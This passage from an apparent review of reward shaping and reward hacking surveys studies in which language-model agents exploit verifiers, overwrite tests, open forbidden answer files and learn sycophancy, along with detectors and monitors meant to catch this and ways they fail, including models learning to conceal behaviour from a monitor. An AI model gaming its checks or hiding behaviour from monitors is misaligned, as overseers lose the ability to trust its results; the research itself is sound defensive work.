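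Removing parts of the method either raised the attack rate or lowered honest success. When the attacker inside the loop couldn't read the verifier, the final attack rate for an attacker that could read it was 91.2%, compared with 63.1% for the full method. A designer testing a shaping should therefore give the attacker the reward code. Dropping the checks on repairs lowered the attack rate to 57.5% but also cut honest success to 71.2%. Collecting up to 15 successful attacks and then making a single repair left the attack rate at 72.5% or higher.

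One coding task shows why repeating the attacks and repairs helped. Each repair depended on some other part of the testing code, and the next attack interfered with that part. The fixer eventually removed these dependencies. An attacker that could read the verifier then failed in all three attempts, though it had succeeded in all three against the version with a single repair.

Agents in training can't normally read the verifier, so 63.1% is a pessimistic figure for them. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet trained an agent on the repaired verifiers, and it's unknown how much the repairs would reduce reward hacking during training.

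Editing the verifier can't fix some tasks. Zhong and colleagues give the example of securely erasing a file. In their test environment, secure erasure leaves the same visible result as ordinary deletion, so no test of the result can show which one the agent used.

### Screening before a large training run

Xiaomi used attacks to prepare for an actual training run. Its paper *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two language models trained by reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks. In earlier experiments, agents had often copied a published fix instead of working out their own. To prevent this, engineers removed leftover files and later versions of the code that might contain the answer, and blocked access to outside sources.

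A dedicated "hack agent" then searched the cleaned environments for remaining weaknesses. It found many ways to exploit them that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training. The engineers fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses, so they repeated the process until the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments. Xiaomi's report plots the share of environments found hackable over these rounds.

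During the training that followed, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories (recorded attempts) for both models. This is encouraging, but each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. If the percentage refers to all of them, there could still have been up to about 500 confirmed hacks per step.

Xiaomi measured this rate itself, using its own grader to confirm the hacks. The grader's stated rule covers attempts that depend on an outside or leaked answer, so the count may leave out wrong programs that passed weak tests, which are the main concern of Rajan's audit. Besides the screening, Xiaomi had trained the models on examples of hacking attempts with corrected reasoning, and it gave confirmed hacks no reward. Little hacking was detected with all these measures in place, so the low rate doesn't show how much the attacks contributed.

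### Stress tests for shaping

Bahrpeyma recommends tests for shaping rewards that change during training, and most of the tests also suit fixed ones. The table shows these tests applied to faults in the corridor.

| Test | What the designer does | Example from the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified signal | Gives deliberately wrong guidance | Paying 0.2 for steps away from the goal makes looping the best policy |
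| Held-out states | Checks a learned reward on states and paths missing from its training data | A network may wrongly reward staying in cell 1 |
| Profitable cycles | Searches for loops that gain reward | Going forward and back collects a plain bonus again and again |
| Terminal-state leaks | Ends episodes in every possible way and checks what potential remains | With a high potential in cell 1, waiting there until the time limit beats finishing |
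| Frozen updates | Trains again with the shaping held fixed | A loop caused by badly timed changes to a potential disappears |

At γ = 0.9, a plain bonus of 0.2 and a potential both keep the straight walk optimal when the guidance is right. In the test with a wrong signal, only the potential does, even though its sign is wrong. If the designer mistakenly gives the plain bonus for moving away, looping returns 0.95 and the straight walk returns 0.90.

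Freezing the updates helps locate a fault. In the earlier example where the potential of cell 1 alternated, the agent gains nothing from the loop once either value is held fixed, so the designer would know to look at the timing of the updates. Freezing also shows whether an agent would learn just as well from a fixed reward.

Bahrpeyma also advises comparing the shaped return with the task return throughout training. For reward code written by a language model, the review suggests automatically checking the code's structure and searching for counterexamples before using it.

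No study appears to have run all the tests on one shaping reward. The review cites none, though Bahrpeyma didn't check which tests earlier papers had run. It does cite two studies that supplied misleading signals, by Hu and colleagues in 2020 and Behboudian and colleagues in 2022. The review also found no benchmark with all the features needed to compare such methods, including naturally sparse rewards and guidance whose quality the researcher can control.

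Stress tests are worthwhile even when a shaping method comes with a proof. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way of turning arbitrary advice into a changing potential and claimed that it preserved the optimal policies. Other researchers adopted it, but Bahrpeyma reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020, in theory and by experiment, that the method can change which policy is best.

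### When an attack finds nothing

Rajan's tests of scientific tasks give the clearest evidence that a failed attack can miss real faults. An attacking agent had up to an hour on each task and was told to try at least three lines of attack. It earned no reward on any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then damaged the reference answers for 40 tasks in simple ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran the original graders on the 780 damaged answers. Five graders accepted clearly wrong answers. The attacker had finished four of those five tasks without earning any reward.

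Known wrong answers can therefore reveal faults that an intelligent attacker overlooks. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a reward for training a model to write formal descriptions of what a program does. A standard verifier checks that the program satisfies the description, but every program satisfies a description that allows any output. So the reward also depends on how many deliberately wrong outputs the description rules out.

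Another way to evaluate an attacker is to plant weaknesses and count how many it uses. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) contains planted weaknesses that software can monitor exactly, so no judge has to decide whether an agent cheated. An attacker that misses many planted weaknesses probably misses natural ones too, but finding all the planted ones wouldn't prove that no natural ones remain.

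A few failed attempts are also weak statistical evidence that a task can't be exploited. Across three benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues counted 295 tasks that Opus 5 could exploit without hints before the repairs. After the repairs, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. But after three failures on a task, its true success rate on that task could still be as high as 63% (with 95% confidence).

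An attacker's knowledge matters as much as its number of attempts. On 53 repaired KernelBench tasks, Opus 5 never succeeded without hints, but it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the verifier. The attacks without hints had missed weaknesses that were already there. An agent in training can't read the verifier, but it can learn something about what the verifier accepts from the reward after each attempt.

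Training also involves far more attempts than a typical attack. Three attacks would almost certainly miss an exploit that works once in 1,000 attempts. In a training step with 25,000 attempts, the exploit would succeed about 25 times if every task had the same weakness. Each success would earn reward, making the agent more likely to repeat the exploit.

The trained agent may also become more capable than the attacker was. Rajan's results suggest this can make a large difference, since the same tests looked more than twice as exploitable with Sonnet 5.5 as with the older Sonnet 4. Both loop studies found that repairs made by a weaker model gave some protection against a stronger one but didn't stop it completely. Zhong and colleagues suggest updating the attacker from time to time or using one from the same generation as the agent. Adversarial Reward Auditing uses what an attacker finds to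 penalise exploitation during training.

A failed attack shows only that the exploits the attacker tried did not work, whereas a certificate covers every policy that meets its assumptions. Rajan therefore recommends that anyone reporting a rate name the attacker and repeat the attack. The designer of a shaped reward should also state the discount factor and episode length, because either can determine whether an exploit yields a higher return than the intended behavior.

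## Can limits on reward or optimisation make an imperfect shaping safe enough?

Attacks and repairs reduce the number of exploits but rarely remove them all. A designer can instead accept that some remain and limit how much an agent gains from them or how far training optimises towards them. Researchers have tried bounding the reward, stopping training early, keeping the agent close to a trusted policy and penalising known exploits.

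Most of this work is about imperfect training rewards in general, and it treats the training reward as a proxy for a "true reward". For shaping, the true reward is the task reward R if the designer is worried only about a bad bonus, or the intended objective if R may also be wrong.

### Bounding a learned score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model trains on scores from a reward model, which was itself trained on people's comparisons of responses. The scores have no upper limit, so a strange response with a very high score can dominate training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. One model, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, produced an almost meaningless string of technical terms. Another, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised Caribbean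 beaches at length without making the comparison.

Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x with

(1/M) Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, yₘ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The M reference responses yₘ come from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. Subtracting their scores centres the reward, and the sigmoid function σ maps each difference to a value between 0 and 1. Reward models usually learn from comparisons using the same function, so each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer y to yₘ.

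PAR follows two design rules that Fu and colleagues drew from comparing common transformations: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Centring matters because it puts ordinary responses on the steep part of the curve. If typical scores for a prompt were around 6, an uncentred sigmoid would give 0.998 for a score of 6 and 0.999 for 7, which would hardly distinguish them. In the experiments, an uncentred sigmoid did much worse than PAR. Using one reference response worked about as well as using ten.

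The sigmoid transformation can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the first always gets a centred score of 1, while the second gets 4 half the time and −1 otherwise. The second has the higher mean score, 1.5 against 1, but after the sigmoid the first has the higher mean, 0.73 against 0.63. By the reward model's estimates, the first policy would win more comparisons with the reference, so the reversal is reasonable if the aim is to win comparisons. But the transformed reward is not equivalent to the original, and a proof about one doesn't apply to the other.

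PAR also does not change which response to a prompt scores highest, because the sigmoid is always increasing. If that response is an exploit, it still gets the highest reward, but by a smaller margin. Raising a centred score from 3 to 6 adds 3 points before the transformation and only 0.045 after it.

This small gain has to exceed a penalty that RLHF normally includes. The penalty is a coefficient, 0.005 in the main experiments, times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become than under the original model. A gain of 0.045 exceeds the penalty only until the response is about 8,000 times as likely. A gain of 3 would exceed it up to a factor of e⁶⁰⁰, so the penalty would impose no practical limit.

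### How well PAR worked

The main experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small language model, and about 33,000 training examples. The reward model was right on about 70% of test pairs. After one pass through the data, PAR performed best among the methods tested, with a length-adjusted win rate of 70.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of written instructions. Fu and colleagues then trained the three best methods for a second pass. PAR's win rate stayed high and fairly steady, while the win rates of the other two fell.

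They also compared PAR with the unshaped score on four models and several training algorithms. The table gives approximate final win rates for three of these runs. PPO and A2C train a second network to estimate returns, while GRPO compares groups of responses instead.

| Model and algorithm | Unshaped score | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, A2C | 40% | 74% |
| Llama3.1-8B, GRPO | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | 84% | 81% |

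The largest failures happened with PPO and A2C. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with the unshaped score, while training with PAR remained stable. In the GRPO run on Llama, however, PAR's win rate also fell, though by less, while its reward kept rising. PAR gave no benefit on Qwen, which showed no lasting exploitation.

Language models judged these comparisons. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 200 examples from a PAR run. One preferred the trained model's response in 70.0% of them and the other in 71.5%, close to the language model judge's 68.5%. However, the two researchers agreed on only 78% of the examples, and they were rating their own method.

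According to the 2026 revision, PAR's main advantage is that reward and win rate stay high together for longer, so it matters less exactly when a designer stops training. PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint, and Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from the comparisons without a reward model, already did well on the same data. Fu and colleagues tested PAR only on dialogue, not on reasoning tasks.

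Their theorem adds little assurance. It bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their γ of 0.999. The bounded score arrives only once, at the end, so its variance can't exceed ¼ even without the theorem. Neither bound limits how much true reward the agent may lose.

Applying PAR's first rule to every step of a longer task wouldn't prevent looping. The corridor's rewards are already bounded, since no step gives more than 1.5, but an agent can collect a bounded bonus repeatedly. Limiting the total bonus would help. If the code gave the 0.5 bonus at most twice per episode, looping would return at most 0.91, compared with 1.85 for the straight walk. The agent would need to know how many bonuses remained.

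### Stopping before the true return falls

Even a flawed reward often helps at first, but Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target) predicts that further optimisation will eventually do harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often this happens in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They paired true and training rewards in four types of small environment, including grids and randomly generated tasks, and increased the optimisation pressure in steps. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

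The cause is geometric. If we plot each possible policy by its visit counts, as in the proof about hackable pairs, the policies fill a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners. Each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Training that starts from a random policy, inside the solid, can move straight in the training reward's direction. This also raises the true return as long as the angle between that direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90°.

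When training reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction and turns to move along the face. Moving in the new direction may lower the true return. Training turns again at each further face, and after each turn the training return rises more slowly and the true return is more likely to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after removing the parts of each reward that no change of policy can affect. Those parts are exactly the potential-based shapings, so adding such a shaping leaves the angle at zero. For the corridor's plain bonuses, we calculate an angle of 34° for a bonus of 0.2 and 73° for 0.5, using the counts of the five actions available in the two cells.

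The stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on this angle. Suppose a training step points at an angle φ from the training reward's direction. The true reward could lie up to θ further away, at φ + θ from the step, and the step could lower the true return if that sum exceeds 90°. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which cos φ < sin θ. In terms of returns, the condition is

(increase in training return)/(distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (the fastest possible rate of increase).

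If θ is 30°, for example, training stops when the return is rising at less than half the fastest rate. The inequality is reversed in the published pseudocode, so implementations should follow the paper's Corollary 1 instead.

We can apply the rule to the corridor, starting with an agent that picks each available action with equal probability. We then always change its policy in the direction that raises shaped return fastest.

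| Bonus | Task return at the start | Task return when the rule stops | Task return if training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0 |

Stopping early prevents a complete failure with the larger bonus, but it needlessly reduces the return somewhat with the smaller one, because full training would have found the straight walk.

In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in true return, but it lost on average about 10% of the true reward in random environments, 20% in tree-shaped ones, 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with a cliff. The rule stops training as soon as return could fall under any true reward within θ, even though more training would still have raised it under most of them.

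These tests used the correct angle θ, which the researchers could calculate because they had written both rewards. If a designer sets θ too small, the agent may lose as much as it would without the rule, whereas setting it too large only stops training earlier than necessary. The designer must also estimate visit counts, and in a large environment these estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation.

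If a designer trusts R and worries only about F, it is much simpler to measure the task return at every checkpoint and keep the best one. The angle rule becomes useful when nobody can measure the true return during training, but in that case θ is also hard to justify.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A reward that is wrong in general may still be reliable for familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea in the correlation-based definition of reward hacking mentioned earlier. A training reward counts as a proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. An agent hacks the reward only if it earns less true return than the base policy.

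In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two rewards are correlated under ordinary driving, but cars trained on the proxy learn to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moves quickly while the drivers behind the blocking cars wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation gave no information about this behaviour.

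A high correlation between the shaped reward and the task reward guarantees little. In the corridor, the shaped reward with the 0.5 bonus has a correlation of 0.89 with the task reward when the agent acts at random, yet the policy that maximises the shaped reward loops and gets no task reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how far the agent may depart from the base policy. Let μ be a policy's visit counts, scaled to add up to 1. Their measure of departure is the chi-squared divergence

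χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)²/μ_base,

summed over all states and actions. It is large if the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true return:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)(proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. For example, with ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any improvement.

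Chi-squared is a natural choice because the proof uses it to bound how much the proxy's error can rise. Part of the proxy follows the true reward, and the rest is error, which in these units has a variance of 1 − ρ² under the base policy. When the visit counts change, the average error can rise by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation. Subtracting this maximum from the proxy gain leaves the part that must come from the true reward.

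Ordinary RLHF instead penalises changes in action probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the logarithmic penalty described above. Small changes in these probabilities can add up over a long task. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is a task where the penalised objective improves while the true return falls.

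Chi-squared also penalises unusual behaviour more heavily than KL. If the agent visits a state and action 1,000 times as often as the base policy, the penalty per visit is about 7 under KL and 999 under chi-squared. When a language model writes one complete response to each prompt, penalising visit counts is the same as penalising action probabilities, because the response leads to no later states. The two penalties differ when a model works through a task over many turns.

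### What the visit-count penalty achieved

Visit counts are hard to calculate in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the penalty. They compared penalties in five environments. The next table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better). For language-model responses, the last column uses the penalty on action probabilities, because it coincides with the penalty on visit counts there.

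| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on action probabilities | Chi-squared on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language-model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

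All the unpenalised agents did much worse than the base policy, while those trained with the chi-squared penalty did better than it in every environment. The penalty made the largest difference in glucose control, where the KL penalty gave no improvement. Its advantage for language models was small, and the "true" reward there was only a larger reward model. In the pandemic task, an agent trained on the true reward scored −2.65, so even the best penalties achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

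The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found by checking the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't tune the penalty this way. But the chi-squared penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which makes it more practical than the table alone suggests.

The theorem gives a recommended strength of √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation. At that strength, an exactly optimised agent can't do worse than the base policy, because repeating the base policy already gives a bound of zero. But it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples at every correlation between 0 and 1 where a better policy exists but the bound can't rise above zero.

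The corridor is another such example. If the base policy acts at random, the recommended penalty stops the agent from looping with either bonus. But by our calculation, no other policy, including the straight walk, scores above the random policy, so the agent has no reason to learn anything. The guarantee also excludes any action that the base policy never takes. And if the base policy never reaches a sparse reward, the true reward is always zero and has no correlation with anything. The method is therefore better suited to improving an agent that already works than to helping an untrained one find its first reward.

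### Putting a price on known exploits

If the designer already knows how an agent can cheat, constrained reinforcement learning can count the cheating as a separate cost and limit it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this on a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time, or hide a patch under a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries.

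Osei first checked two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One hid the dirt, reached the maximum sensor reading of 24 and delivered nothing. The other, an honest policy, reached 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average. An agent could therefore get a near-maximum reading either way, and hiding dirt takes fewer steps.

The training reward was the change in the sensor reading plus potential-based shaping, minus penalties. The agent received a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended after 40 steps. An agent trained without these penalties covered two of the four patches of dirt and delivered none, while the agent trained with them covered none and delivered two.

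The cost has an unusual property in this environment. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must have been covered, delivered or still in the agent's hands at the end, so

sensor gain = deliveries + cost.

The two final runs fit the equation, with 2 = 0 + 2 for the first agent and 3 = 2 + 1 for the constrained one. The final 1 is a unit of cost, which means the constrained agent finished with dirt it hadn't delivered, although the paper describes that agent's policy as free of abandonment.

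A hard cap of K on the cost would therefore guarantee that deliveries fall short of the sensor gain by at most K. With K = 0, the two totals would be equal for every permitted policy. Osei derives the cap but doesn't test it. The cap would be harder to enforce than a ban on covering dirt, because the code records abandoned dirt only at the last step, when it's too late to prevent it.

The experiment is weak evidence that the penalty itself helped. The constrained agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the unconstrained agent's level. The demonstrations evidently mattered, but Osei reports no run with demonstrations and no penalty. Both agents also trained on one fixed layout.

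### What each limit requires

The methods differ in what the designer must know before training and how much protection that knowledge provides. The last column relates each method to the four guarantees described earlier.

| Method | What the designer must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Preference as Reward | A reward model and at least one reference response per prompt | None of the four; tests show a longer safe period of training |
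| Early stopping | An upper limit on the angle between the two rewards | No loss along the training path |
| Visit-count penalty | A base policy and the correlation under it | No worse than the base policy; a bounded loss from the optimum if the base policy is nearly optimal |
| Hard cap on cost | Every exploit and a way to count each one | In Osei's grid, a bounded loss; with a cap of zero, the same order for all permitted policies |

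The correlation is easier to estimate than the angle, because people can rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour and the designer can compare their ratings with the training reward. The angle also depends on rewards in places the base policy rarely visits, which the sample barely covers. The visit-count penalty is therefore more practical when the true reward is hard to measure, as long as the base policy is good enough to fall back on.

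A hard cap gives the firmest limit, but only on exploits the designer has listed. If an agent in Osei's grid could also blind the sensor, the cost would stay at zero while the sensor reading rose, and the equation would no longer hold. To limit unlisted exploits, the designer needs a way to detect them as they appear.

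## Can exploitation be caught and penalised during training?

When an agent starts to exploit a shaped reward, its shaped return keeps rising while a separate measure of the task stalls or falls. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.2, this happens if an agent that was slowly finishing the task switches to looping. A designer who plots both measures can see this and stop the run. Some researchers have tried to act sooner, with detectors that flag exploitation in individual responses and reduce the reward for those responses, much as Xiaomi gave confirmed hacks no reward.

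### A late warning

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured when this warning appears. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a judge's scores and added a bonus of 0.5 to any response with a chosen unwanted feature, such as self-praise. The judge's score acts as the task reward, and the bonus as a bad shaping reward. The models learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step where two measures had passed set thresholds: the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478.

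The gap is an average, so it grows only as the exploit spreads. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.05 means one response in ten already has the feature. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Measurements of task performance are also noisy, so a small fall between two checkpoints may be due to chance.

The task measure must also stay out of the reward, or the agent may learn to exploit its flaws too. Even a measure that nobody trains on can share the reward's flaws. One model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without it. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored slightly higher (10.5 against 8.5), so a designer who watched only that benchmark would have thought the bonus was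 harmless. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the exploit suited the benchmark's judge.

An earlier warning may be possible. *SimHack* (2026) uses records of 325 training runs on coding tasks to predict when detectable hacking will begin under a new training set-up. Its predictions were more accurate than estimates from five real runs of that set-up. Using it to choose training problems delayed the start of hacking by 96.6%.

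### A hacker and an auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method for language models trained on a reward model's scores. The first stage trains a detector before the main run, and the second uses the detector to adjust the reward.

In the first stage, the reward model stays fixed. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from it, while a small network called the Auditor learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from genuine responses. The Auditor takes in the reward model's activations, the internal numbers behind its score, and outputs A, the estimated probability that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is the score plus 0.5 × log A, minus a penalty for drifting too far from normal language. The Hacker therefore gains most from exploits that the Auditor misses.

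The Auditor needs labelled examples. Responses that people preferred serve as the good examples, and the Hacker's outputs supply the bad ones. These outputs need filtering because the Hacker sometimes earns a high score with a good response. Beigi and colleagues rate each output by (1 − C)G. G is the amount by which the output outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. C measures how closely the output's difference from the rejected response matches the preferred response's difference from it, in direction, within the reward model's activations.

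Suppose the preferred response scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the rating is 0.2, because the Hacker's response seems to have more of what people liked. If C is 0.3, the rating is 1.4, and the Hacker's response is probably an exploit.

In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed and a new policy trains on the score multiplied by Aᵏ, with k set to 2 or 3. Among high-scoring responses, A averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring these gives 0.79 and 0.04, so an exploit loses nearly all its reward. The formula works only for positive scores, since multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08 and reward the exploit.

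Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), needlessly long answers, and code written to game visible tests. They used three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Gamed code | Code passing held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
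| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a stronger KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The method also produced less sycophancy, shorter answers and less gamed code than four other baselines, which changed how the reward model was built or trained. The comparison with the retrained reward model is the most informative because both methods used the same Hacker's exploits, so the Auditor added something beyond better training data. Even so, the final model gamed the tests in nearly one in five solutions, far more often than before reinforcement learning.

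The Auditor's accuracy is less clear because two measures of it conflict. At the chosen settings, it wrongly flagged 4.4 to 6.8% of genuine responses and missed 5.2 to 8.6% of exploits. The paper also reports AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit. Random guessing would score 0.5. The error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85, but the reported values for the three tasks are only 0.79 to 0.84. The two evaluations presumably used different responses, and the Auditor may do worse on ordinary ones than the error rates suggest.

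Exploitation spread between tasks. Training the Hacker only to game code raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. The Auditor's skill transferred well between sycophancy and length (AUC 0.75 to 0.77), but much less well to or from code (0.55 to 0.62). An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, but lowered code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. A designer therefore can't assume that a detector trained on some exploits will recognise a very different one.

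### Penalising an internal signal

A detector can also check a language model's activations for signs of forbidden behaviour. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used such signals as rewards to reduce false statements. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used them to penalise reward hacking.

In the Countdown task, the model Qwen3.5-9B combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. The exact target is in a separate file that the model is instructed not to open. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 on the first attempt and slightly less on later ones.

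The detector is a direction in the model's activations that separates forbidden from permitted behaviour. The researchers found it either from the model's own tool calls or from unrelated examples of honest and dishonest programming. For each run through the task, they took the highest reading along this direction and compared it with those of the other 31 runs in its group. They subtracted up to 0.4 for each standard deviation above the group's average and added the same amount for each one below.

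At full strength, a run that opens the file, solves the task on the first attempt and has a reading 1.5 standard deviations above average earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An honest run that needs two attempts and has a reading 0.5 standard deviations below average earns 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. With the real penalties, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end it solved 96 to 98% of tasks honestly. All figures are averages over three training runs.

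Fel and colleagues also tried removing every sample in which the agent opened the file before calculating the update, but this worked in only one of three training runs. Removing a sample stops training from reinforcing it but doesn't discourage the behaviour, which may be why the result was unreliable.

Honesty was unusually easy to reward in this task because the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model that noticed this could earn full reward without using the file. Once it had learned the pattern, the honest strategy earned as much as the exploit, so the penalty only had to make the exploit slightly worse. An exploit that earns much more than honest work would be harder to suppress.

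The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden file containing the best move, although the models had not trained on chess.

| Model | Opened the forbidden file | Solved without opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary Countdown training | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a separate, fixed model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

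This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but both tasks involve the same exploit, opening a file that the prompt forbids.

The researchers then checked whether a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, could still detect forbidden calls after training. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when the training algorithm could trace the detector's reading back through the network, but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 when it treated the reading as a fixed number. With a fixed number, the algorithm can reduce the penalty only by making low-reading responses more likely, whereas tracing also lets it directly change the activations for the same response. A probe refitted to the trained model reached an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98 in every case.

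### The penalty is another shaping reward

A detector's penalty becomes part of the reward the agent learns to maximise. If D is the detector's output and λ the size of the penalty, the agent trains on R + F − λD, so the full shaping reward is F − λD. Multiplying a score r by Aᵏ has the same effect, because it subtracts (1 − Aᵏ)r from the score.

The earlier results about shaping therefore also apply to the detector. Suppose D depends only on the state and action, and the agent may act at random. By Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, a useful reward is then safe for all policies only if F − λD leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Even a very accurate detector is unlikely to meet that condition. When the detector reads the agent's activations, the penalty for a given action can also change as the network learns.

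In the corridor, a detector can fail despite good accuracy. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the detector deducts 0.5 for each step back it catches. If it catches every one, looping returns only 0.26, well below the straight walk's 1.85. If it misses one in ten at random, looping still returns only 0.50.

Now suppose the agent can step back either by turning round or by walking backwards, and the detector misses only walking backwards. If one in ten of the backward steps in its test data were made that way, its accuracy on backward steps would again be 90%. But an agent that always steps back by walking backwards is never penalised, so looping returns 2.63 and is again the best policy.

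Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a similar difference in real training. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could earn full reward by overwriting the tests, using ten random seeds per experiment. Penalties based on a probe or a language-model judge failed in most runs. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, did as well or better, even though the probe and judge were at least as accurate before training.

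If a detector's errors are random, the agent has no pattern to exploit, so the outcome depends mainly on average reward. Passing the tests earned 3 and code that compiled earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3 and a detector that is right 90% of the time, overwriting the tests earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 1.25 on average, including penalties for false alarms. Overwriting the tests becomes the better choice if the detector's accuracy falls below about 83%, or below 75% if honest attempts succeed half the time.

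Easier problems reduced hacking in the experiments. Without a detector, hacking became established in all runs on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set.

A larger penalty doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wong and colleagues found that weak or infrequent penalties failed to stop the hacking. Strong penalties suppressed more of it, but under the most severe setting 40% of runs collapsed into giving almost only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues also report, as do Fel and colleagues, that training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal behaviour from it.

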